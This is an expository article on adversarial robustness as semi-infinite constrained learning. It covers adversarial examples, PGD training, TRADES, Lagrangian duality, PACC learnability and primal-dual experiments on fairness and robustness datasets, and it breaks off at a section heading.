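# Adversarial robustness as semi-infinite constrained learning

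## Background: adversarial training before 2020 and the idea of a dual problem

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter the predicted class. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters until it makes few mistakes on the training data. Adversarial training first searches for the small change to each training input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters on the changed input. The method came out of computer vision in the mid-2010s. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) rewrote it as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints and then applied duality, a standard tool for constrained problems, in place of the search for the worst change.

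### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network give a correctly classified image a wrong label of their choosing. They found such changes for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, labelled a set of quite different pictures "ostrich" after such changes. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced it to zero. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks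 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a panda and a nearly identical picture that the network mislabels.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the large effect of tiny adversarial changes, compared with random noise, to arithmetic in high dimensions. Suppose a linear model's score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can move every input in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by ε times *n* times the average absolute weight. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the score rises by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow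 and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and their experiments supported this.

The changes that the classifier must withstand form the perturbation set, Δ. The usual choice limits the change to any single pixel:

$$\Delta=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

where the norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. Typical values are ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. This Δ is a crude stand-in for "changes a person would ignore". It leaves out rotations, for example, which other researchers have studied as perturbation sets of their own.

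### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters θ and ℓ for its loss on one labelled input. Ordinary training minimises the nominal loss, the average of $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ over the data. Adversarial training minimises the robust loss:

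$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on each data point, computed against the current parameters, and the outer minimum is the training. If the robust loss is close to zero, no perturbation in Δ can fool the classifier except on rare inputs, whatever method the attacker uses. The formula therefore specifies robustness to every perturbation in Δ, whereas earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks.

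Someone still has to compute the inner maximum. The cheapest attempt, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on this one-step attack at large ε learned to resist that attack and almost nothing else. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big]$$

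Here η is the step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ moves the result to the nearest point of Δ. For the pixel-wise limit, this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. The steps go uphill in the loss, and the method is called "descent" because the attack is treated as descent on the negative loss. On CIFAR-10 they started from a random point in Δ and took seven steps of 2/255. Training then updates θ by an ordinary gradient step at the perturbed inputs. Each PGD step needs its own pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

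PGD would be guaranteed to find the highest loss if the loss were a concave function of δ, since a concave function has no local peaks below its highest one. A neural network's loss is not concave in δ, so PGD can stop at a peak far below the highest. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that this matters little. For each of five test images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at peaks that lay far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient methods find, but it can't rule out an isolated higher peak that they miss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged.

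Later tests found errors that PGD had missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) replaced the gradient steps with an exact search on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and in every case the search proved a higher error than PGD had found. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to the fixed step size and some to the loss function. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant changes no predictions, but the gradient of the usual loss can then round to exactly zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. When they ran their stronger attacks on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy was lower than reported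 in all cases but one.

Better engineering can narrow this gap, but a fast method that closes it for every network is unlikely to exist. *Reluplex* (2017) introduces a method for proving properties of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It also proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar hardness result for networks with only two layers.

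Any δ that PGD returns lies in Δ, so its loss is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training in practice therefore minimises an underestimate of the robust loss.

### The cost in nominal accuracy, and fixed penalties

Making a classifier robust also reduces its accuracy on unperturbed data. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Part of this drop might come from a weakness in the training method. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that for some data no method can achieve robustness without losing accuracy.

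Their example has a label *y* equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95, and −*y* otherwise. There are also *d* weak features, each an independent normal variable with variance 1 and a small mean *my*. With *d* = 10,000 and *m* = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting *y*, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.06, which is 2*m*, in the direction of −*y*, the average moves to the wrong side of zero and the same classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The shift barely changes the strong feature, whose values are ±1.

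The general bound takes only a few lines. Let *a* be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and *b* its error rate where the strong feature disagrees. The overall clean error is

$$s=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

After the attack, the weak features of an input with label *y* look exactly like those of an input with label −*y*. So the classifier gets the attacked input right only where it would have got the corresponding clean input of the other class wrong. With probability *p* the strong feature still points to *y*; the input then looks like a clean one of class −*y* whose strong feature disagrees, and the chance of a correct answer is *b*. With probability 1 − *p* the chance is *a*. Hence

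$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ p\,b+(1-p)\,a\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,s$$

where the last step uses *p* ≥ 1/2. With *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that photographs don't behave like the toy model, because the classes in standard image datasets lie far enough apart that an accurate and robust classifier should exist. It concludes that the trade-off in these datasets "is *not intrinsic*". That seems a fair objection to treating the toy model as a law about images. It is less help to somebody training a network, because adversarial training may not find such a classifier even if one exists, and experiments still showed a loss of clean accuracy.

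The usual remedy was to put both goals into one objective with a fixed weight between them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already averaged the clean and the attacked loss half and half, and reported that they saw no need to try other values. The best-known version by 2019 was TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the robust error in two. A classifier fails on an input under attack either because it already gets the clean input wrong, or because it gets the clean input right but the decision boundary lies within reach of Δ. The first part is the nominal error; the second they call the boundary error. TRADES has a smooth substitute for each:

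$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The second term compares the classifier's output on the perturbed input with its output on the clean one, without using the true label. This term is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and PGD again maximises it. The weight β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) is fixed throughout training.

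In their sensitivity test on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. For the main experiments they set β to 1 or 6. β controls the trade-off, but a given value doesn't correspond to a particular level of nominal loss. Someone who needs the nominal loss to stay below a given level has to train at several values of β, measure the loss, and choose one, then repeat the process for the next dataset. Robey and colleagues also object that classical learning theory guarantees that the weighted sum carries over from training data to new data, but not that each of the two terms does.

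The alternative is to state the limit as a constraint first, then compute the weight from it. Duality is the theory of how constraints and weights correspond.

### Duality on a problem with one variable

Take the problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x\ge 1$. The answer is plainly $x=1$, with value 1. To reach it by duality, write the constraint as $1-x\le 0$ and add it to the objective with a weight ν ≥ 0, the dual variable. The result is the Lagrangian:

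$$L(x,\nu)=x^2+\nu\,(1-x)$$

For a fixed ν this is an unconstrained problem with a penalty, the same kind of object as TRADES with a fixed β. Setting the derivative $2x-\nu$ to zero gives $x=\nu/2$. Putting that back in gives the smallest value of the Lagrangian for each ν, called the dual function:

$$g(\nu)=\frac{\nu^2}{4}+\nu-\frac{\nu^2}{2}=\nu-\frac{\nu^2}{4}$$

A weight of 1 yields $x=0.5$, which violates the constraint. A weight of 3 yields $x=1.5$, which satisfies it but makes the objective larger than necessary. The dual problem is to maximise *g* over ν ≥ 0. Its derivative $1-\nu/2$ vanishes at ν = 2, where $x=1$ and $g(2)=1$, the optimal value of the original problem.

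A simple iteration also finds ν = 2 without calculus. It starts at ν = 0, and each round minimises the Lagrangian over $x$ and then adds the violation, $1-x$, to ν. The first round gives $x=0$ and ν = 1, the second $x=0.5$ and ν = 1.5, and the third $x=0.75$ and ν = 1.75. The weight ν keeps growing towards 2 as long as the constraint fails. This limit is also the rate at which the optimal value rises as the constraint tightens. If the constraint is $x\ge c$ instead of $x\ge 1$, the optimal value is $c^2$, which rises at a rate of 2 at $c=1$.

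That *g* never exceeds 1 is no accident. If *x* satisfies the constraint and ν ≥ 0, then the penalty $\nu(1-x)$ is zero or negative, so

$$g(\nu)\ \le\ L(x,\nu)\ \le\ x^2$$

Weak duality means that every value of the dual function is a lower bound on the optimal value of the original (primal) problem. This holds whatever the shape of the objective, so it applies to neural networks too. The duality gap is the difference between the primal and dual optimal values, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

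For convex problems, the standard sufficient condition for a zero gap is Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies all the inequality constraints strictly, such as $x=2$ here. If the problem is convex, Slater's condition holds and the optimal value is finite, then the gap is zero and some finite $\nu$ attains the dual optimum. Without a strictly feasible point, there may be no such $\nu$. For example, minimising $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$ leaves only $x=0$, so the optimal value is 0. The dual function is $-1/(4\nu)$, which approaches 0 as $\nu$ grows but never reaches it.

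Strong duality can also fail when the problem is not convex. If we keep the objective $x^2$ and the constraint $x\ge 1$ but allow $x$ only the values 0 and 2, the best feasible choice is $x=2$, with value 4, and it is strictly feasible. The Lagrangian equals $\nu$ at $x=0$ and $4-\nu$ at $x=2$. The dual function is the smaller of the two, and its maximum is 2, at $\nu=2$, so the duality gap is 2. At $\nu=2$ both values of $x$ minimise the Lagrangian, including $x=0$, which violates the constraint. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so Slater's condition alone does not guarantee a zero duality gap there.

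### Infinitely many constraints

A semi-infinite program, in the classical definition, is an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. One example is to find the least number *t* such that $\delta(1-\delta)\le t$ for every δ between 0 and 1. This problem has one variable, *t*, and one constraint for each δ. The solution is $t=1/4$, and only the constraint at δ = 1/2 holds with equality.

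That *t* is the maximum of $\delta(1-\delta)$, and the same trick removes the maximum from the robust loss. For a data point (*x*, *y*) and a number *t*,

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t\ \ \text{for every }\delta\in\Delta$$

The largest loss over the perturbations of a data point is at most *t* exactly when the loss at every perturbation is at most *t*. Minimising the robust loss is therefore the same as minimising the average of *t* over the data, with one constraint for each perturbation of each data point. Robey and colleagues call this a semi-infinite program, although each data point has its own *t*, so a continuous data distribution gives infinitely many variables as well as infinitely many constraints.

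## 2019 to 2020: a theory of learning under constraints

The constraints of a semi-infinite program apply to a whole data distribution, but a learner sees only a sample from it, so a classifier can satisfy a constraint on the training data and violate it on new data. For a single loss, classical learning theory guarantees that if the class of models is not too rich for the size of the sample, the average loss on the sample is close to the average over the distribution for every model in the class at once. Robey and colleagues object to weighted sums such as TRADES because this guarantee covers the sum but not its individual terms.

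Suppose a classifier must keep its nominal loss below 0.30, and someone trains it to minimize the sum of its nominal and robust losses. On the training data the two losses are 0.25 and 0.75, for a sum of 1.00. On new data they are 0.45 and 0.56, for a sum of 1.01. The sum is almost unchanged, but the nominal loss is now 50% above its limit.

Applying the same theory to each loss separately removes this problem. Another one remains even with unlimited data. Suppose there are only three classifiers to choose from:

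| Classifier | Nominal loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the nominal loss must be at most 0.3, B is the best choice, but minimising the robust loss plus a fixed weight *w* times the nominal loss never selects it. The minimiser is C when *w* is below 1.125 and A when *w* is above it. At 1.125, A and C tie at 1.1125, while B scores 1.2375. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning*, warned of worse cases, in which no choice of weights leads to a model that meets the constraints.

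A richer class of models closes this gap. Suppose a classifier's output is a weighted average of A's output and C's, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. If the loss is a convex function of the output, the classifier's loss is at most the same weighted average of A's and C's losses, so its nominal loss is at most 0.3 and its robust loss at most 0.775. It meets the limit and beats B. If the class contains every such average, the problem is convex and the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. The results of 2019 and 2020, from a group at the University of Pennsylvania, all depend on some form of this richness.

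### Zero duality gap in reinforcement learning

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, studied agents that act over time. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent maximises one expected reward while keeping others above given levels:

$$\max_\pi\ V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)\ge c_i,\qquad V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

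Here $r_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent reaches its goal by going left twice, and going right leads to a dead end. Policy A always goes left and always succeeds, while policy B always goes right and always fails. A policy that averages their action probabilities goes left half the time at each step, so it succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas the average of their success rates is half.

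Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero anyway, provided that the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof replaces the policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each combination of state and action:

$$\omega(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,p^t_\pi(s,a)$$

where $p^t_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability density of being in state *s* and taking action *a* at time *t*. Every $V_i$ is a linear function of ω. An older theorem by Vivek Borkar shows that the occupation measures of all policies form a convex set. So for any two policies there is a third whose rewards are exact averages of theirs. In the example it goes left with probability one half at the start and, if it gets to the middle, always goes left again. That policy succeeds half the time.

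In practice, a policy is a neural network, which can't represent every possible policy. If a network can approximate any policy to within κ (the total difference in action probabilities in any state), then the loss from solving the dual with networks is at most proportional to κ. Paternain and colleagues showed that, even over an infinite future, the approximation errors change the occupation measure by at most κ/(1 − γ), or 100κ when γ = 0.99. They also acknowledged that most networks in use don't meet the approximation assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

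Their test used a small grid world with two bridges between the agent and its goal. The shorter route crossed the unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when an exact shortest-path method solved the inner maximisation, and shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced that method. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. The gap grew as they made the policy's description of the grid coarser.

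The argument requires one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample with a nonzero duality gap, in which these probabilities may vary within a range and the agent has to plan for that uncertainty. The gap closes only when the range shrinks to a point. An ordinary constrained problem with zero duality gap can therefore have a nonzero gap in its worst-case version.

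### The empirical duality gap

Chamon and colleagues moved from agents to supervised learning. They started from the ideal problem of minimising one expected loss over all functions φ in some large convex space, while keeping *m* other expected losses below limits $c_1,\dots,c_m$. This problem has no duality gap if the losses are convex and Slater's condition holds. Nobody can solve it directly, because the space is infinite-dimensional and the data distribution is unknown. They solved its dual instead, with a network in place of φ and sample averages in place of expectations, and bounded the resulting error.

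The cost of using a network follows from a neat piece of algebra. Suppose that some network lies within κ, on average over the data, of every function in the space. If the losses are *L*-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the output changes the loss by at most *L* times as much, replacing φ by that network changes each loss by at most *L*κ. The Lagrangian then rises by at most $(1+\sum_i\nu_i)L\kappa$. Adding this amount to the Lagrangian is the same as adding *L*κ to the objective and lowering every limit by *L*κ:

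$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_0]+L\kappa+\sum_{i=1}^m\nu_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]-(c_i-L\kappa)\big)$$

This is the Lagrangian of a slightly stricter convex problem, which has a zero gap of its own and optimal dual variables $\tilde\nu_i$. Writing $P^\star$ for the ideal optimum and $D_\kappa$ for the dual value over networks, we get

$$P^\star\ \le\ D_\kappa\ \le\ P^\star+\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde\nu_i\Big)L\kappa$$

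The lower bound holds because the networks are a subset of the functions, so the minimum over the networks cannot be smaller than the minimum over the functions. The upper bound follows from weak duality applied to the ideal problem at the weights $\tilde\nu$.

Sampling adds a further error of at most

$$2B\sqrt{\tfrac1N\Big[1+\log\tfrac{4(2N)^{d}}{\delta}\Big]}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where *B* bounds the losses, *N* is the sample size and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With *B* = 1, *d* = 100, δ = 0.05 and a million samples, this is about 0.076. For a modern image classifier, whose VC dimension exceeds the number of training images, the formula gives more than *B* and so carries no information. The theorem explains why the error should fall with more data and better networks, but it can't certify a particular deep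 network.

Chamon and colleagues solve the dual of the sampled problem over networks. The sampled problem is not convex in the parameters, and there may be a large gap between its optimal value and that of its dual. But the dual's optimal value is close to that of the ideal problem over functions, which is the problem that matters.

They tried the method on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint limited how much the predicted probabilities could change when only the recorded gender changed. Without it, a small network was about 83% accurate, and changing the recorded gender left its prediction the same for about 96% of the test cases. With the constraint, that share rose to 99.7% and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The dual variable settled near 0.65. Since the limit was 0.001, doubling it would have lowered the loss by no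 more than about 0.0007.

### PACC learnability

Later in 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, turned these bounds into a theory of what it means to learn under constraints. Their problem allows two types of constraint:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\phi\in\mathcal H}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_0}\big[\ell_0(\phi(x),y)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_i}\big[\ell_i(\phi(x),y)\big]\le c_i,&& i=1,\dots,m\\ &\ell_j(\phi(x),y)\le c_j\ \text{ for almost every }(x,y)\sim\mathfrak D_j,&& j=m+1,\dots,m+q\end{aligned}$$

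An average constraint limits the expected loss, while a pointwise constraint limits the loss at every data point, except on a set of probability zero. Each constraint can have its own data distribution. For fairness, an average constraint limits how much predictions change on average when a protected attribute changes, and a pointwise constraint limits the change for every individual. For robustness, $\mathfrak D_0$ is the distribution of ordinary data and another distribution supplies attacked inputs. Training minimises the loss on ordinary data while keeping the loss on attacked inputs below a limit.

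The starting point is Leslie Valiant's idea of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning from 1984. A class is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance τ and failure probability δ, some sample size is enough for a learner to get within τ of the best expected loss in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. Probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning asks the same learner for more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned model $\hat\phi$ must satisfy

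$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_0}[\ell_0(\hat\phi(x),y)]\le P^\star+\tau\\ &\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_i}[\ell_i(\hat\phi(x),y)]\le c_i+\tau\\ &\Pr_{\mathfrak D_j}\big[\ell_j(\hat\phi(x),y)\le c_j\big]\ge 1-\tau\end{aligned}$$

for every average constraint *i* and every pointwise constraint *j*. The model has to be near-optimal and near-feasible on the true distributions at the same time. For a pointwise constraint, "near-feasible" has a particular meaning: up to a share τ of the data may break the limit, and by any amount. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which deals with pointwise constraints, still describes PACC learnability as PAC learnability with a feasibility requirement added.

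The obvious learner solves the same constrained problem on the sample. Chamon and Ribeiro call this empirical constrained risk minimisation. Their theorem states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable by this rule exactly when it is PAC learnable, and that

$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

samples from each distribution are enough, where *C* is a constant and *d* the VC dimension. This is the same rate as without constraints, so halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. The argument for feasibility is short. The sample averages are within τ of the true averages for every model at once, and the learner's model meets the limits on the sample, so it misses the true limits by at most τ. Each constraint brings its own chance of failure, and these add up. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) accordingly lets the sample size depend on the number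 of constraints.

The one-sentence argument for near-optimality overlooks that the true optimum can violate an average constraint on the sample. Suppose one classifier has zero objective loss and errs on exactly 30% of a group for which the limit is 30%, while another has an objective loss of 1 and errs on 10%. The first is the true optimum, but its error rate on a random sample exceeds 30% nearly half the time, however large the sample. The learner must then return the second, whose loss is 1 too high. If the learner instead allows each average constraint a slack of τ on the sample, the true optimum passes with high probability, and the result is within 2τ on both the objective and the constraints. PAC and PACC learnability are therefore still equivalent, but showing this requires a slightly different rule from the one Chamon and Ribeiro wrote. Pointwise constraints don't cause this problem,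 because the true optimum satisfies them at almost every point a sample can contain.

### The dual theorem for convex losses

Empirical constrained risk minimisation settles how much data is needed, but someone still has to carry it out. With a network $f_\theta$ the sampled problem is not convex in θ, and even finding parameters that meet the constraints can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore passed to the empirical Lagrangian:

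$$\hat L(\theta,\nu)=\frac1{N_0}\sum_{n}\ell_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nu_i\Big[\frac1{N_i}\sum_n\ell_i-c_i\Big]+\sum_{j=m+1}^{m+q}\frac1{N_j}\sum_n\nu_{j,n}\,(\ell_j-c_j)$$

where each loss stands for its value at $f_\theta(x_n)$ and $y_n$. An average constraint has one dual variable. A pointwise constraint has one for every data point, so 30,000 people mean 30,000 weights. The learner solves $\max_{\nu\ge0}\min_\theta\hat L(\theta,\nu)$.

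The theorem about this learner has several assumptions:

- Every loss takes values between 0 and *B*, is *M*-Lipschitz and is convex in the model's output. The objective loss $\ell_0$ is also strongly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- The hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is convex: it contains every average of two of its members.
- The networks form a PAC learnable subset of $\mathcal H$, and for every function in $\mathcal H$ some network is within κ of it at every input. Without pointwise constraints, closeness on average over the data is enough.
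- Some network meets the constraints strictly even after we lower every limit by *M*κ, and for every sample some network meets the sampled constraints strictly.

The theorem requires losses to be convex in the network's output but not in its parameters, so it allows deep networks. It also requires losses to be bounded. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so it meets this condition only for networks that keep that probability above some positive constant. The theorem does not cover losses that are not convex in the output, such as the error rate.

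Under these assumptions Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that the dual learner is nearly PACC. It meets the constraints as in the definition, and its objective loss is at most $P^\star+\tau_0+\tau$, with

$$\tau_0=\Big(1+\sum_{i}\tilde\nu_i+\sum_j\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak D_j}[\tilde\nu_j(x,y)]\Big)M\kappa$$

where $\tilde\nu$ are the optimal dual variables of the problem with the lowered limits. The proof goes from the ideal problem to the dual that a computer can handle. Replacing the ideal problem by its own dual costs nothing, by Slater's condition and convexity. Replacing functions by networks costs the approximation error τ₀, by the same tightening argument as before. Replacing expectations by sample averages costs the estimation error τ, which shrinks as the data grow. Richer networks reduce κ but raise the VC dimension, so they pay off when data are plentiful.

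The approximation error depends on how hard the constraints are to meet. If there is one constraint and some model satisfies it with margin *g*, that model's Lagrangian is at most *B* − *g*ν. The dual optimum can't be negative, so the optimal ν is at most *B*/*g*. With *B* = 1, a margin of 0.5 keeps the optimal ν to at most 2, but a margin of 0.01 allows it to reach 100, and τ₀ could then reach 101*M*κ. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* notes that once τ₀ is as large as the largest possible loss, the near-optimality guarantee holds trivially and only feasibility remains.

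The feasibility half of the theorem is the weaker one. Suppose a model outputs a single number *x* between 0 and 1, with objective $(1-x)^2$ and constraint $x\le0.5$. The optimum is *x* = 0.5, with value 0.25. If the "network" can produce only 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, then κ = 0.05 and all the assumptions hold. The dual optimum is at ν = 1 with value 0.2525, close to 0.25 as the theory predicts. But at ν = 1 both 0.45 and 0.55 minimise the Lagrangian, and 0.55 breaks the constraint. Chamon and Ribeiro argue in their proof that a broken constraint would let the dual variable grow without limit and drive the dual value to infinity. However, the minimising model changes as the dual variable grows, and just above ν = 1 it is 0.45, which satisfies the constraint. The violation is small, the same size as κ, but more data won't remove it.

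Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, describe the general obstacle, which is that without convexity the dual solution fixes only an average of the constraint losses over several minimisers, not the loss of any one of them. In the example, 0.45 and 0.55 average to 0.5. They also object to the words "every distribution" in definitions like this one, because Slater's condition restricts which distributions are allowed and the margin *g* enters the bounds, so the sample size in practice depends on the distribution.

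### The primal-dual algorithm

To solve the dual problem, Chamon and Ribeiro alternate between training and adjusting the weights, much like the iteration for $x^2$ and $x\ge1$:

1. Set every dual variable to 1.
2. Train the network on the current Lagrangian until its value is within *r* of the minimum.
3. Measure each constraint at the trained network and update its dual variable, with step size η:

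$$\nu_i\leftarrow\Big[\nu_i+\eta\Big(\frac1{N_i}\sum_n\ell_i-c_i\Big)\Big]_+\qquad \nu_{j,n}\leftarrow\Big[\nu_{j,n}+\frac{\eta}{N_j}\,(\ell_j-c_j)\Big]_+$$

4. Return to step 2, for *T* rounds in all.

The symbol $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A weight rises while its constraint is violated and falls while the constraint is satisfied with slack. Step 2 is ordinary training with a fixed penalty, and the theory assumes that it comes within *r* of the minimum, whatever the weights. This is a strong assumption for non-convex training, but no stronger than the one behind any penalised method.

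The guarantee adds an optimisation error to the approximation and estimation errors:

$$P^\star-r-\beta-\tfrac{\eta}{2}S-\tau\ \le\ \hat L\ \le\ P^\star+r+\tau_0+\tau$$

Here β is a precision that the user chooses, and *S* is at most the sum of $(B-c)^2$ over the constraints. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the optimal ones. For any network, the minimum of the Lagrangian over θ is a concave function of the weights, and the constraint violations are approximately its gradient. The squared distance therefore shrinks by at least 2ηβ in every round where the dual value is too low by more than the stated error. If it starts at $U_0$, there can be at most $U_0/(2\eta\beta)$ such rounds.

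With one constraint, $U_0=4$ and η = β = 0.01, this allows 20,000 rounds, each a complete training run. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that the amount of computation can be prohibitive, and in their experiments updated the weights after every epoch (one pass through the data). They state that the guarantee doesn't hold for that version. The guarantee bounds the value of the Lagrangian, which is again a weighted sum. A version of the theorem in their appendix adds that the final model is approximately feasible, but the proof covers only the value.

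### Experiments on fairness and robustness

On the Adult dataset, Chamon and Ribeiro used a network with 64 hidden units and a pointwise limit of 0.001 on the change in predictions. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of test predictions without the constraint, 0.1% with it, and 0.2% with an average constraint whose limit was 0.0005. They acknowledge that hiding the gender column would also make the classifier invariant, but the constrained approach also produces dual variables, which show for which people invariance was hardest to achieve. About 96% of these variables ended at zero, and the people with the largest ones were more often married, non-white, born outside the United States and holders of a master's degree.

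COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, was a harder test, with constraints on 13 changes of gender, race or both. The unconstrained network was 69.4% accurate, but changing gender alone altered 21.4% of its predictions. Changing gender and also switching race between African-American and Caucasian altered 28.8%. Under average constraints, none of the 13 changes altered more than 0.02% of the predictions, and accuracy fell to 67.9%.

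To test robustness, they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. Ordinary training gave 93.5% accuracy on clean images and zero under a PGD attack with ε = 0.04. They then trained with a limit on the loss for images that a five-step PGD attack had perturbed by up to 0.04. Clean accuracy fell to 88%, and accuracy under the attack rose to 85%. Under a stronger attack with ε = 0.08, accuracy dropped to 9%. Training at ε = 0.1 made the model more robust but lowered its clean accuracy to 84.6%.

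Chamon and Ribeiro made accuracy fall more slowly as perturbations grew by drawing a different ε for each attack from a distribution with mean about 0.07. Clean accuracy was close to 87%, and accuracy was still 67% at ε = 0.12. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 5% at ε = 0.01. A random ε also improved accuracy under larger perturbations there, without lowering clean accuracy below that of fixed-ε training. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, so the robust accuracies may be too high, for the reasons that Croce and Hein documented. Chamon and Ribeiro also report accuracies for these runs but not the attacked loss, so it is unclear whether the limit held on new data.

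The theory covers this experiment less well than it covers fairness, because every distribution in the constrained problem is fixed before training. PGD computes its perturbations from the current network, so the distribution of attacked images changes with every update of θ, a case the theorems don't cover. Chamon and Ribeiro kept the step size for the dual variable small so that the network would seem almost constant between updates of that variable, and they saw no instability.

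## Early 2021: why the duality gap can vanish for non-convex losses

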